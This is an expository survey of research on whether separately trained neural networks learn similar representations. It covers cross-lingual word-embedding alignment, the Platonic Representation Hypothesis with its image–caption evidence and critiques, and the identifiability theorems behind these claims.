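Δ predicted the accuracy of the method without word pairs well across these eight language pairs, with a correlation of about 0.89. But in *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained word spaces in several different ways and found that a worse Δ tended to go with better translation.

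Matching also failed when the two sets of vectors were trained on different kinds of text. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, using 1.1 million sentences of each. English and Spanish vectors matched well when both came from the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they did not.

Changing the algorithm had the most striking effect. Accuracy was 81.9% with skip-gram vectors for both languages, but fell to 0.00% when Søgaard and colleagues retrained the Spanish vectors with CBOW, another option in the same fastText program. With skip-gram for both languages, a wider window or different lengths of letter sequence still left accuracy above 80%. The Spanish CBOW vectors were not defective, since their similarities agreed with human ratings about as well as those of the skip-gram vectors.

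### A failure of the search

A score of zero could mean either that no good rotation exists between the spaces or that the program failed to find one. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, separated these explanations by matching English with English. They trained five algorithms on two non-overlapping samples of Wikipedia. Given no word pairs, Conneau and colleagues' software matched at least 99% of test words when both spaces came from the same algorithm. It matched none for any of the ten combinations of different algorithms, even when both had been trained on the same sample.

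Hartmann and colleagues then supplied 5,000 known words and computed the Procrustes rotation. It matched between 96.7% and 99.9% of test words for every combination, including 99.9% for CBOW and FastText, so a good rotation existed in every case. The discriminator had learned to distinguish the two sets of vectors too quickly for the map to catch up, and centring or rescaling the vectors did not help. The failure may also depend on details of the set-up, because Conneau and colleagues had reported matching English vectors from different algorithms.

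The drop from 81.9% to zero is therefore poor evidence that skip-gram and CBOW arrange words differently. Cannistraci and colleagues later needed only 15 known words to match word2vec with fastText. But even with a 99% match between words, many of their neighbours can differ. Training the same algorithm twice does not always produce equivalent vectors either. According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), fastText can get quite different scores on word analogies when it is trained on the same Wikipedia text in a different order.

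Hartmann and colleagues also noticed that FastText vectors all point in roughly the same direction. When vectors do this, the cosine score for relative representations is high even for unrelated spaces.

Some of the failures between languages were also failures of the search. Søgaard and colleagues mention that about one run in ten succeeded for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) introduced a more robust program, later known as VecMap. For each word, the program sorts its similarities to all other words in the same language by size. These sorted lists can be compared across languages without knowing which words correspond, and a word and its translation should have similar lists. The first dictionary made this way for English and Italian was right for only 0.52% of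 words, but that was enough to start from. The program then alternates between fitting a rotation to its current dictionary and making a new dictionary from the rotated vectors.

On English and Finnish, this program averaged 32.6% over ten runs. Conneau and colleagues' software never got above 1.7% on the same vectors.

Better search methods did not make the spaces identical. English words and their Italian translations had an average cosine of only 0.58 under the best rotation that Artetxe and colleagues could fit with known word pairs. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) fitted separate linear maps to different regions of the vocabulary, such as the words around "multivitamins". The further apart two regions were, the more their maps differed, so a single linear map for the whole space is an approximation.

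The spaces may also agree more in broad outline than in detail. When Søgaard and colleagues used vectors of 40 numbers instead of 300, accuracy rose from almost nothing to 15.3% for Finnish and rose to 24.2% for Greek, but fell to 50.3% for Spanish. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) also reports that the neighbour graphs of two languages became more alike when the vectors had fewer dimensions.

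### Small corpora and short training

Two years later, the same three researchers argued in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) that much of the mismatch between languages came from poor training, not from the languages themselves. Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of poor training from that of language differences. This time they fitted the map on known word pairs, which tests the spaces more directly than searching for a map without them.

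Their best evidence again comes from matching English with English. They trained one space on all of Wikipedia and the other on part of it. Frequent words matched perfectly only once the smaller text had a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. Most low-resource languages have less text than that. Stopping the training early also made the match worse. Differences between languages can't explain either result, since both spaces were English.

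The comparisons between languages are less conclusive. When Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish text down to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, the mean reciprocal rank for English and Spanish fell from 0.57 to 0.04, slightly below the score for Quechua. Too little text is therefore enough to ruin a match, but because both scores were near the bottom of the scale, we can't tell from them whether Quechua would match well with more text.

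The gap between the Basque and Spanish scores shrank from 0.291 to 0.243 when the texts had the same size and topics, and to 0.129 when every word was also reduced to its dictionary form. That last step narrowed the gap by lowering the Spanish score from 0.663 to 0.533. The Basque score also fell slightly, from 0.420 to 0.404, so removing the word endings did not make Basque easier to match.

The 2020 paper therefore answers part of the 2018 one. It shows that corpus size and training length matter a great deal, and that one cannot blame a poor match on the language without controlling for them. It does not revisit the effect of using different algorithms, since both sides always used the same one, and it controls for topic only within Wikipedia.

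There is also some evidence that matching the content of the texts is not enough. *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2019) used texts that were translations of each other. Vectors trained separately and then matched by VecMap without word pairs scored 65.4% for Spanish and English but 26.3% for Finnish and English. Training both languages together raised the Finnish score to 65.2%, although joint training uses the translations and so forces some of the agreement. The Finnish text was about a ninth as long as the Spanish, so a shortage of data may be part of the reason here as well.

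### What different text does to the match

Marchisio and colleagues give the clearest figures on text from different sources. They matched several sets of English vectors with Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors trained on at most about a million lines of news. All the vectors came from skip-gram, but the English ones in the last two rows came from a different implementation. The figures are percentages of correct translations for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, in that order.

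| English training text | With word pairs | Without word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lines of news | 15.2, 14.4, 11.6 | 13.2, 12.6, 3.2 |
| 93 million lines of news | 16.0, 13.5, 11.0 | 5.9, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 34 million lines of web pages | 10.5, 10.0, 8.4 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

With known word pairs, using more news text made little difference to accuracy, while using web text reduced it by about 30%, so changing the kind of text weakens the match between the spaces. Without word pairs, even VecMap failed completely with web text. It also failed for two languages when the only changes were more news text and another version of skip-gram.

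This limits the claim that models trained on different data arrive at the same structure. The most successful tests used two large samples of Wikipedia or two of its large language editions. Under those conditions, a rotation could match even spaces produced by different algorithms almost word for word, at least within English. The match was weaker for text on different subjects, for small corpora and for distant languages.

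Modern language models show some of the same pattern. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of small transformer language models, each trained on a single language, when given translations of the same sentences in nine languages. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78, against 0.17 with the sentences shuffled so that translations no longer lined up. For individual words the figures were 0.38 and 0.03, so the models' hidden states matched less closely for words than for whole sentences.

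CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and it was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). These models had nearly the same design, but Zhou and colleagues report that their main findings also held for five larger models from different research groups. As with word vectors, a plain rotation was better at finding translations than more flexible maps, even though the flexible maps fitted the vectors more closely.

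## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its evidence from images and captions

The word-vector experiments compared text with text. In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT reported that the representations in language models also resemble those in image models, and made this the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis claims

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, neural networks are the prisoners, and photographs and texts are the shadows. The shared statistical model that Huh and colleagues propose describes the world outside the cave, meaning which events happen and which tend to happen together.

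The hypothesis claims that different networks represent the world in similar ways, that this similarity grows as networks become more capable, and that they are converging on a model of reality. The last claim is what it adds to the "Anna Karenina scenario" that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak described in 2021, in which all successful networks represent the world alike.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, further divide the claim about reality into three versions: the shared structure might be accurate, it might be growing more accurate, or it might capture reality at its most fundamental level. Each could be false even if networks agree more every year, because the networks could all be learning the same errors. Networks could also become more accurate without becoming more alike. A score such as mKNN measures only agreement, so the claim about reality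 needs a separate argument.

### Vision models compared with each other

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They fed each model 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset and computed mKNN with ten neighbours for pairs of models. To measure ability, they trained a simple classifier on each model's vectors for each of 19 image-classification tasks. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's score on it. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved.

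Models that solved many tasks had closely matching representations, while those that solved few had more varied ones. This fits the claim that agreement grows with ability, but the strong models may also agree partly because their designs and training images were similar. The 17 vision transformers among the 78 models shared a basic design and had mostly learned from large collections of real pictures. Of the rest, 49 were small networks of a single design, each trained on a different set of real or synthetic images, nine were larger networks trained on synthetic images, and one had random weights. A network that has seen only synthetic images will probably do badly on photographs and differ from a network that has seen other synthetic images.

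### Comparing pictures with captions

The second experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Each picture and its caption have the same number, which is all mKNN needs. For item 1, it takes the ten pictures closest to picture 1 in the vision model's embedding space and the ten captions closest to caption 1 in the language model's. If picture 57 is on one list and caption 57 is on the other, the two models share that neighbour.

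In symbols, if xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ its caption, the two models supply two tables of similarities:

K_img(i, j) = f_img(xᵢ)·f_img(xⱼ)

K_text(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ)·f_text(yⱼ)

For each item, mKNN compares the ten highest entries in its row of each table, leaving out the item's similarity to itself.

Huh and colleagues did not know in advance which layers would agree, so they scored every pairing of a language model layer with a vision model layer and kept the highest score. For each language model layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a caption. For each vision model layer, they took the vector that summarizes the whole picture. Picking the best of several hundred scores gives a higher result than picking one pair in advance, and larger models have more layers to pick from. Later work tried to correct this problem. The averaging also mattered, because the hidden state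 of the last token alone gave no strong sign of agreement.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the test covered 11 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues ranked them by how well they predicted four million tokens of web text. Agreement with vision models rose roughly linearly with prediction ability. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models.

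CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures and their captions, scored highest on agreement with language models. This is not evidence that separately trained models converge, because CLIP's training included language. Its agreement fell after further training only to classify pictures.

Huh and colleagues reasoned that if agreement reflects accuracy, language models that agree more with vision models should also do better at other tasks. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But both sets of scores could rise because larger models trained on more data do better at most things.

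Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the test with 21 language models, including newer ones, and the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a set with long, careful descriptions. On DOCCI, agreement also correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on the math test GSM8K. Koepke and colleagues had found that, on the Wikipedia set, recent models no longer followed the original trend when reasoning tests measured their ability. The trend therefore holds for some data and some abilities, but agreement with vision is a poor general measure of a language model's ability.

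### What a score of 0.16 means

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, the two models shared about 1.6 neighbours for an average item, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues noted that the maximum score is 1 and left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

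Herbst and colleagues score pairs of models of the same kind to give reference points. All the scores below use ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

| Spaces compared | Items | mKNN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated spaces | Any | 0.01 | Chance |
| Language and vision, highest score | Wikipedia | 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B (text) and DINOv3 (vision) | Wikipedia | 0.14 | Herbst and colleagues |
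| Best text and vision pairs | COCO, DOCCI | Above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two text models | Wikipedia | About 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two vision models | Wikipedia | Up to 0.54 | Herbst and colleagues |

Two good models of the same kind share only about half their neighbours, so a realistic maximum score is about 0.5, not 1. A score of 0.16 is about a third of that. With better captions, the score rises to more than 0.3. People wrote the COCO and DOCCI captions to describe the pictures, whereas Herbst and colleagues call the Wikipedia captions short and noisy.

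On COCO and DOCCI, separately trained models had higher mKNN scores than the paired image and text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from matched pictures and captions. Such training places each picture near its own caption, but it does not require the picture's neighbours among other pictures to correspond to the caption's neighbours among other captions. Paired encoders can therefore match pictures to captions well and still have a low mKNN score.

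The agreement also involves only a small part of each space. Most of it remained when Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors to the roughly 100 directions in which they varied most. The language models' original vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

Some of the missing agreement comes from the captions and not from the models. Five people describing one photograph will mention different things, so a language model's vector for a single caption reflects both the scene and one person's choice of words. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, works out how much this lowers CKA. Let B be the table of variances and covariances that come from differences between scenes, and W the same table for differences between captions of one scene. If there is only one version of each picture, the CKA measured with the average of r captions is

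measured CKA = true CKA × ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖

where "true" refers to the value with unlimited captions per scene. If W is equal to B, for example, the factor is 1/2 for one caption and 1/1.2, or 0.83, for five. A true CKA of 0.6 would then come out as 0.3 with one caption and 0.5 with five.

Kutlu tested the method on 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. Predictions based on two captions per clip came within 0.004, on average, of the CKA measured with 6, 12 and 18 captions. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned more closely with vision models than any of the seven-billion-parameter language models did, but after correction it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on the video clips. A ranking based on single captions can therefore partly measure how sensitive models are to wording. Kutlu's formula applies to CKA and can't be used to correct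 the 0.16, but it shows that even two models that represented every scene identically would score below 1.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why networks might converge. One, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain as tasks are added. It predicts that networks trained on many tasks will agree more than networks trained on few, even if they have no task in common.

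The argument doesn't establish that networks must share one geometry. Adding tasks can't enlarge the set of workable representations, but later layers can still cancel any invertible stretch, so more than one geometry can remain workable. The argument by itself also gives no reason for the workable representations of two networks to overlap if the networks learn entirely different tasks. They will overlap only if the tasks depend on the same underlying facts.

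Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks saw only code names and answers, never a map. Networks trained on one task each arranged the cities quite differently. Among networks trained on two or three tasks, with no task in common, average CKA rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks had also reached high accuracy, so better performance alone does not explain the increase. But all the networks had the same design, and every task depended on the same city coordinates.

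Agreement was much lower in a similar experiment with a less uniform set of tasks. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small networks to compute properties of reordered lists, such as how often a number is followed by a smaller one. When each network learned one property, pairs of networks had an average CKA of 0.14 if their properties were mathematically related and 0.09 if not. With four properties each and none related, the average was 0.29, as the multitask argument would predict. Yet adding one or two related pairs of properties lowered the average slightly, and four related pairs raised it only to 0.36. Training on more tasks seems to make networks more similar, but in this setting most of the difference between them remained.

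Under the capacity hypothesis, large networks trained on the same objective should have more similar representations than small ones, even if their designs differ. The hypothesis assumes that each objective has a single best representation. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger networks can come closer to it and therefore to each other. If several different representations work equally well, extra capacity is no reason to expect networks to learn the same one.

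Extra capacity alone could make networks less alike, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. The simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to explain why larger networks would converge anyway. Networks tend to find simple solutions, partly because methods such as weight decay penalize large weights and partly because of how networks learn in general. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which would lead them to the same simple solution. If so, strengthening the bias while keeping size, data and accuracy the same should make networks more alike. The 2024 experiments did not test this, because they compared finished models that differed in many ways at once.

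Ramidi and Scharp observe that all three arguments explain why agreement might grow, but not why it exists at all. The arguments also don't show that the shared solution must describe the world. To support that claim, Huh and colleagues argue that a model of reality is useful for many tasks, and they add a derivation in which certain networks learn the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between events in a simplified world.

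### Acknowledged limits

The limit Huh and colleagues discuss most is that different kinds of data contain different information. A description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information the two kinds of data share and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models can agree.

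They tested this on pictures with very detailed captions. A language model shortened the captions to several lengths, and agreement between language and vision models increased with caption length. Herbst and colleagues found the same with DOCCI captions cut to between 10% and 75% of their length. Missing information therefore partly explains the low scores, but probably not fully. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between models of the same kind.

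Wikipedia may also be an unusually favourable source. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote the study by Koepke and colleagues and had advised three of the four MIT researchers, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and texts contain similar information by design, whereas much of what people encounter is hard to translate from one form to another. This is compatible with the captions being short and noisy, because a brief caption can leave out most of a picture and still name its main subject.

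Huh and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to systems that do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a specialist system may do best with shortcuts that do not resemble the world. The researchers had not seen the same degree of convergence in robotics, which has no standard way to represent the state of the world.

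"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also raises the possibility that researchers make models alike. Developers often aim for human-like behaviour and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. This is a serious alternative explanation for the caption experiment, because the language and vision models were all transformers. Their agreement could come from shared engineering choices rather than from the reality their data describe.

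The result also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues built a score that equals CKA when it includes all 1,024 items and becomes more local as it includes fewer neighbours. Agreement clearly rose when the score included few neighbours, but the trend was inconclusive when it included many. You and colleagues report that, in later tests corrected for model size, models increasingly shared neighbours without agreeing on the distances to them. The 2024 evidence therefore supports growing agreement about which items are close together, which is much weaker than a common geometry in the strict sense.

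### Agreement with each other and agreement with reality

Agreement between models does not by itself show that they represent the world accurately. They could share the same errors, as two maps copied from one faulty survey would.

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that models are converging but disputes the Platonic interpretation. Every measure used in the argument compares items with other items, and even the PMI derivation ends in a statistic about which observations occur together. Nothing in the mathematics requires an ideal form behind the data. The paper instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and treats categories as useful groupings that people maintain through what they do. Language and pictures are connected because the same people use both, under the same physical constraints. On this view, models would be converging on current human practice, and their shared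 geometry should shift as that practice changes.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to ask what it takes for an internal state to be about something. Suppose a state becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be correct. The correlations are the same in both cases, and even a second network whose activity matched perfectly wouldn't settle the question. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state and how that use contributes to success or failure, which similarity scores don't measure. They don't dispute the more modest claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

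Ramidi and Scharp object to the idea that the shared structure is fundamental. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how things affect us. The same water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. These examples count against reading the hypothesis as a claim about the deepest level of reality, a reading that the reference to Plato invites. They count less against the formal version, in which an "event" may be anything that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Stories and drawings of dragons exist, so a model of the world's texts and pictures should include them.

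*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation from neuroscience. In biology, an organism's "Umwelt" is the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, and neither view is more correct. The hypothesis is that systems develop similar representations to the extent that their inputs, goals and resources overlap, and that there is no single best representation for all of them to approach.

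If all networks are approaching one optimum, their differences should be mostly error, varying from one network to the next and shrinking as the networks improve. If Bosch and colleagues are right, some differences should be systematic, with vision models sharing features that language models lack. The gap between 0.5 within one kind of data and 0.14 across kinds fits the second prediction better. Incomplete captions could produce the same pattern, but longer captions did not close the gap, which weakens that explanation.

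The best reply to these objections is that something must cause the agreement. As Quanta Magazine explains, models trained on the same data might agree only because they have learned the same quirks of that data. Pixels and words have few quirks in common, so a structure that appears in both probably comes from what the pictures and texts are about. Phillip Isola, one of the four MIT researchers, says that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". Ramidi and Scharp accept much of this. The world shapes human experience, which shapes both kinds of data. For example, people on a hike come across mountains and trails together, so the two appear together in their writing and photographs.

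This reply makes it likely that the shared structure contains information about the world, but only about the world as people notice, photograph and describe it. In one test, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and arranged 20 colour words by their vectors in language models. The two arrangements roughly matched each other and a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. The chart is independent of the models, but it describes human vision rather than the physics of light.

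Checking whether a representation matches the world requires knowing the right answer, as Park did in the experiment with cities. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation in its vectors formed a recognizable map of the world. A linear function could also recover the true coordinates from most of the single-task networks, even though those networks differed in how they arranged the cities overall. Networks can therefore encode the coordinates accurately without having similar geometries. Park also calculated every answer in the training data from the true coordinates, so the data had none of the human selection that affects photographs and captions.

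## Mathematical arguments for expecting agreement

Training scores a network on its outputs, and many different sets of internal vectors can produce the same outputs. A proof that networks must agree therefore has to establish what the best possible model outputs and how much the vectors can vary without changing those outputs. For word2vec and next-token prediction, the vectors can still differ by an invertible linear map, which can change angles and nearest neighbours. Proofs of agreement up to a rotation exist for some other training methods, but they need strong assumptions about the data.

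### What word2vec's objective fixes

Word2vec learns two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Users normally keep the first and discard the second. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram training does to the dot product x = w·c of a word vector and a context vector. Training raises x whenever the word and the context occur together, and lowers it whenever the pair comes up among the k random negatives. The part of the objective that depends on x is

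#(w,c) log σ(x) + k (#(w) #(c) / |D|) log σ(−x)

where # counts occurrences, |D| is the total number of word–context pairs and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

#(w,c) σ(−x) = k (#(w) #(c) / |D|) σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the solution is

w·c = log(#(w,c) |D| / (#(w) #(c))) − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

Suppose a text has a million word-context pairs. "Cat" is the word in 1,000 of them, "purr" is the context in 500, and they occur together in 50. If they were independent, we would expect them to occur together in 0.5 pairs, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(50/0.5) = log 100, or about 4.6. With five negative samples per pair, the best dot product of their vectors is log(100/5) = log 20, or about 3.0.

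The derivation assumes that every dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors with many dimensions. It also fails for pairs that never occur together, whose PMI is minus infinity. When Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on Wikipedia with five negative samples, the objective ended 39% away from its optimum with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000.

Even a perfect fit would not fix the angles between words. Let W hold the word vectors and C the context vectors, one per row, so that WCᵀ holds all the dot products. For any invertible table A,

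(WA)(C(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = WAA⁻¹Cᵀ = WCᵀ

For example, the word vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have dot products of 2 and 5 with the context vector (2, 3). If we triple the second coordinate of each word vector and divide the context vector's second coordinate by three, the dot products stay the same, but the angle between the word vectors changes.

Levy and Goldberg factorized a table of PMI values directly, and could assign the scale of each direction entirely to the words or split it evenly between words and contexts. Both choices give the same dot products, but the even split produced much better word vectors. The PMI result therefore can't by itself explain why Hartmann and colleagues could match English word spaces almost perfectly with a rotation, so something else in training must have narrowed the choice of vectors.

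### From co-occurrence to a shared geometry

Huh and colleagues avoid this freedom by using one encoder for both sides of the dot product. Their derivation models the world as a sequence of discrete events, z. A camera turns each event into an image x, and a writer turns it into a text y. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish positive pairs, which are images from nearby moments, from negative pairs, which are images chosen at random.

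By Bayes' rule, the best possible log odds that images a and b form a positive pair are

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant = PMI(a,b) + constant

where P(a,b) is the probability that the two occur close together. If the learner calculates these odds as f(a)·f(b), perfect training gives

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a,b) + c

Stretching f would now change both sides of the product, with nothing to cancel it. Only a rotation leaves all the products the same.

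The step from images to text requires the observations to be one-to-one, meaning that every event has exactly one image and one text, and no two events share either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their events do, and so do the two corresponding texts, so the PMI values are equal for images, texts and events. The constant c may differ between the two models, but it cancels in the squared distance f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b). The image model and the text model would therefore have identical distances between all items, so they would agree up to a rotation and a shift.

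This step fails when observations lose information. Suppose a beach at dawn and a beach at dusk are equally common, and both have the caption "a beach". If fishing boats appear near the dawn scene four times as often as chance predicts and near the dusk scene at the chance rate, the image model should learn PMI values of log 4 and 0. The text model has only one caption for both scenes, with a PMI of log 2.5, so no rotation can match the two models' representations. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations.

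An encoder that fits the PMI table exactly may not exist either, because one set of vectors can't produce every possible table of dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that it exists under a smoothness condition they call "somewhat strict". The condition holds only in worlds where different events never occur together more often than chance. For 1,000 equally likely events that co-occur about half as often as chance, the condition requires all the PMI values between different events to lie within about 0.007 of each other, which would leave almost no structure to learn. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect it can be relaxed.

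Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. PMI may differ between training sets. Vectors with at most a few thousand dimensions can reproduce a PMI table covering billions of items only if the table has a very simple structure, and Bangachev et al. know of no evidence that it does. Contrastive models such as CLIP also learn a scaling factor during training, which changes the best solution. It is also unclear how the derivation applies to language models, which aren't contrastive learners of this kind.

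Even two contrastive learners can end up with different geometries. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed two standard contrastive objectives in a small idealized world. With unlimited data, one learner produces squared distances D and the other produces 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a fixed setting of the model. The formula preserves the order of distances, so every item has the same nearest neighbours in both spaces, but it changes the ratios between distances. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become 0.36 and 1.73, and CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners are trained on.

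### What next-token prediction fixes

A language model calculates the probability of the next token y after a text x from a dot product,

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the hidden state in the last layer, g(y) is an output vector for the token, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map connects their hidden states.

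The proof compares two possible next tokens, a and b. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). This number must be the same in both models. If the hidden states have M dimensions, M suitable pairs of tokens give M equations, which combine into

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between output vectors in the two models. If both tables are invertible, f′(x) is a fixed linear map of f(x) for every text. This requires at least M + 1 tokens whose output vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. GPT-2 meets the requirement on numbers easily, with about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, 768 dimensions.

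The theorem applies to the last layer only. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a measure unaffected by linear maps, and found much higher agreement in the last layer than in three earlier ones. They also trained small image networks and found that agreement rose with the amount of data and network size. The four GPT-2 models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, a case the theorem doesn't cover, so their agreement is consistent with the theory but doesn't directly test it.

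Real models never give exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar vectors. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models with nearly equal outputs and unrelated vectors. In one such pair, the first model's output vectors for several labels form a circle, with the inputs for each label clustered around its vector. The second model has the labels in a different order around the circle, and each cluster moves with its label, so both models choose the same label for every input. Making the output vectors longer makes both models more confident, so their probabilities become almost identical while the two arrangements stay as different as before.

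In one such series, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the average correlation between the two models' vectors after the best linear fit never rose above 0.001. The divergence gives little weight to improbable outputs, but the proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on those outputs' exact log probabilities. For example, two models can both give "truck" nearly all the probability for a picture, while one gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion.

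Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar reordering in two training runs of one network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. The runs had almost the same test loss, but the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the models performed about equally well without having nearly equal outputs.

They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on how log probabilities vary across all inputs and outputs. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The measure ignores a particular class of linear maps, and the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by both measures, which somewhat supports the idea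 that larger models agree more.

The details of training can remove some of the remaining linear freedom. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one table of weights and rebuilds it with another. Under idealized gradient descent, any initial imbalance between the two tables persists, so two runs from random starts end with different angles between their vectors, however much data they use. With weight decay, only one balance between the tables minimizes the penalty, so the resulting spaces differ only by a rotation. This may help explain why rotations often work better than the theory of next-token prediction or word2vec suggests. However, several of the theorem's predictions failed in tests on networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

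### A theorem for joint-embedding models

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun proved that separately trained models of different kinds of data can agree up to one rotation. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar vectors to the two inputs of a positive pair, and a second term in its objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

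The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states. Each kind of data gives every state a distinct observation, and the positive pairs must link any two states equally often in images and in text. Under these conditions, replacing states with images or captions only relabels them, so both models solve the same problem. If its best solution is unique up to a rotation, both models find the same geometry.

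Balestriero and LeCun proved this uniqueness for models that minimize the squared distance within positive pairs while keeping their vectors whitened. The positive pairs link the world's states into a network, and a model with k dimensions learns the network's k strongest patterns. The solution is unique up to a rotation if the kth pattern is strictly stronger than the (k+1)th.

The result is stronger than the one for language models because of whitening. A linear map between two whitened spaces must be a rotation, since any stretch would make some directions vary more than others. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the objective, which makes every model's embeddings vary equally in all directions.

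A further result allows each state to have many observations, such as captions with different wording or photographs from different angles. Agreement up to a rotation still follows if each positive pair consists of two independent observations of the same scene or of related scenes. Balestriero and LeCun call these "good views". "Bad views" are two altered copies of one observation, such as one caption with different words hidden. Both copies share the caption's wording, so the model may use some dimensions to represent wording, and no image model can match those dimensions. As in the derivation by Huh and colleagues, each observation must still identify its state completely, so a caption that leaves out half of a picture violates the assumption.

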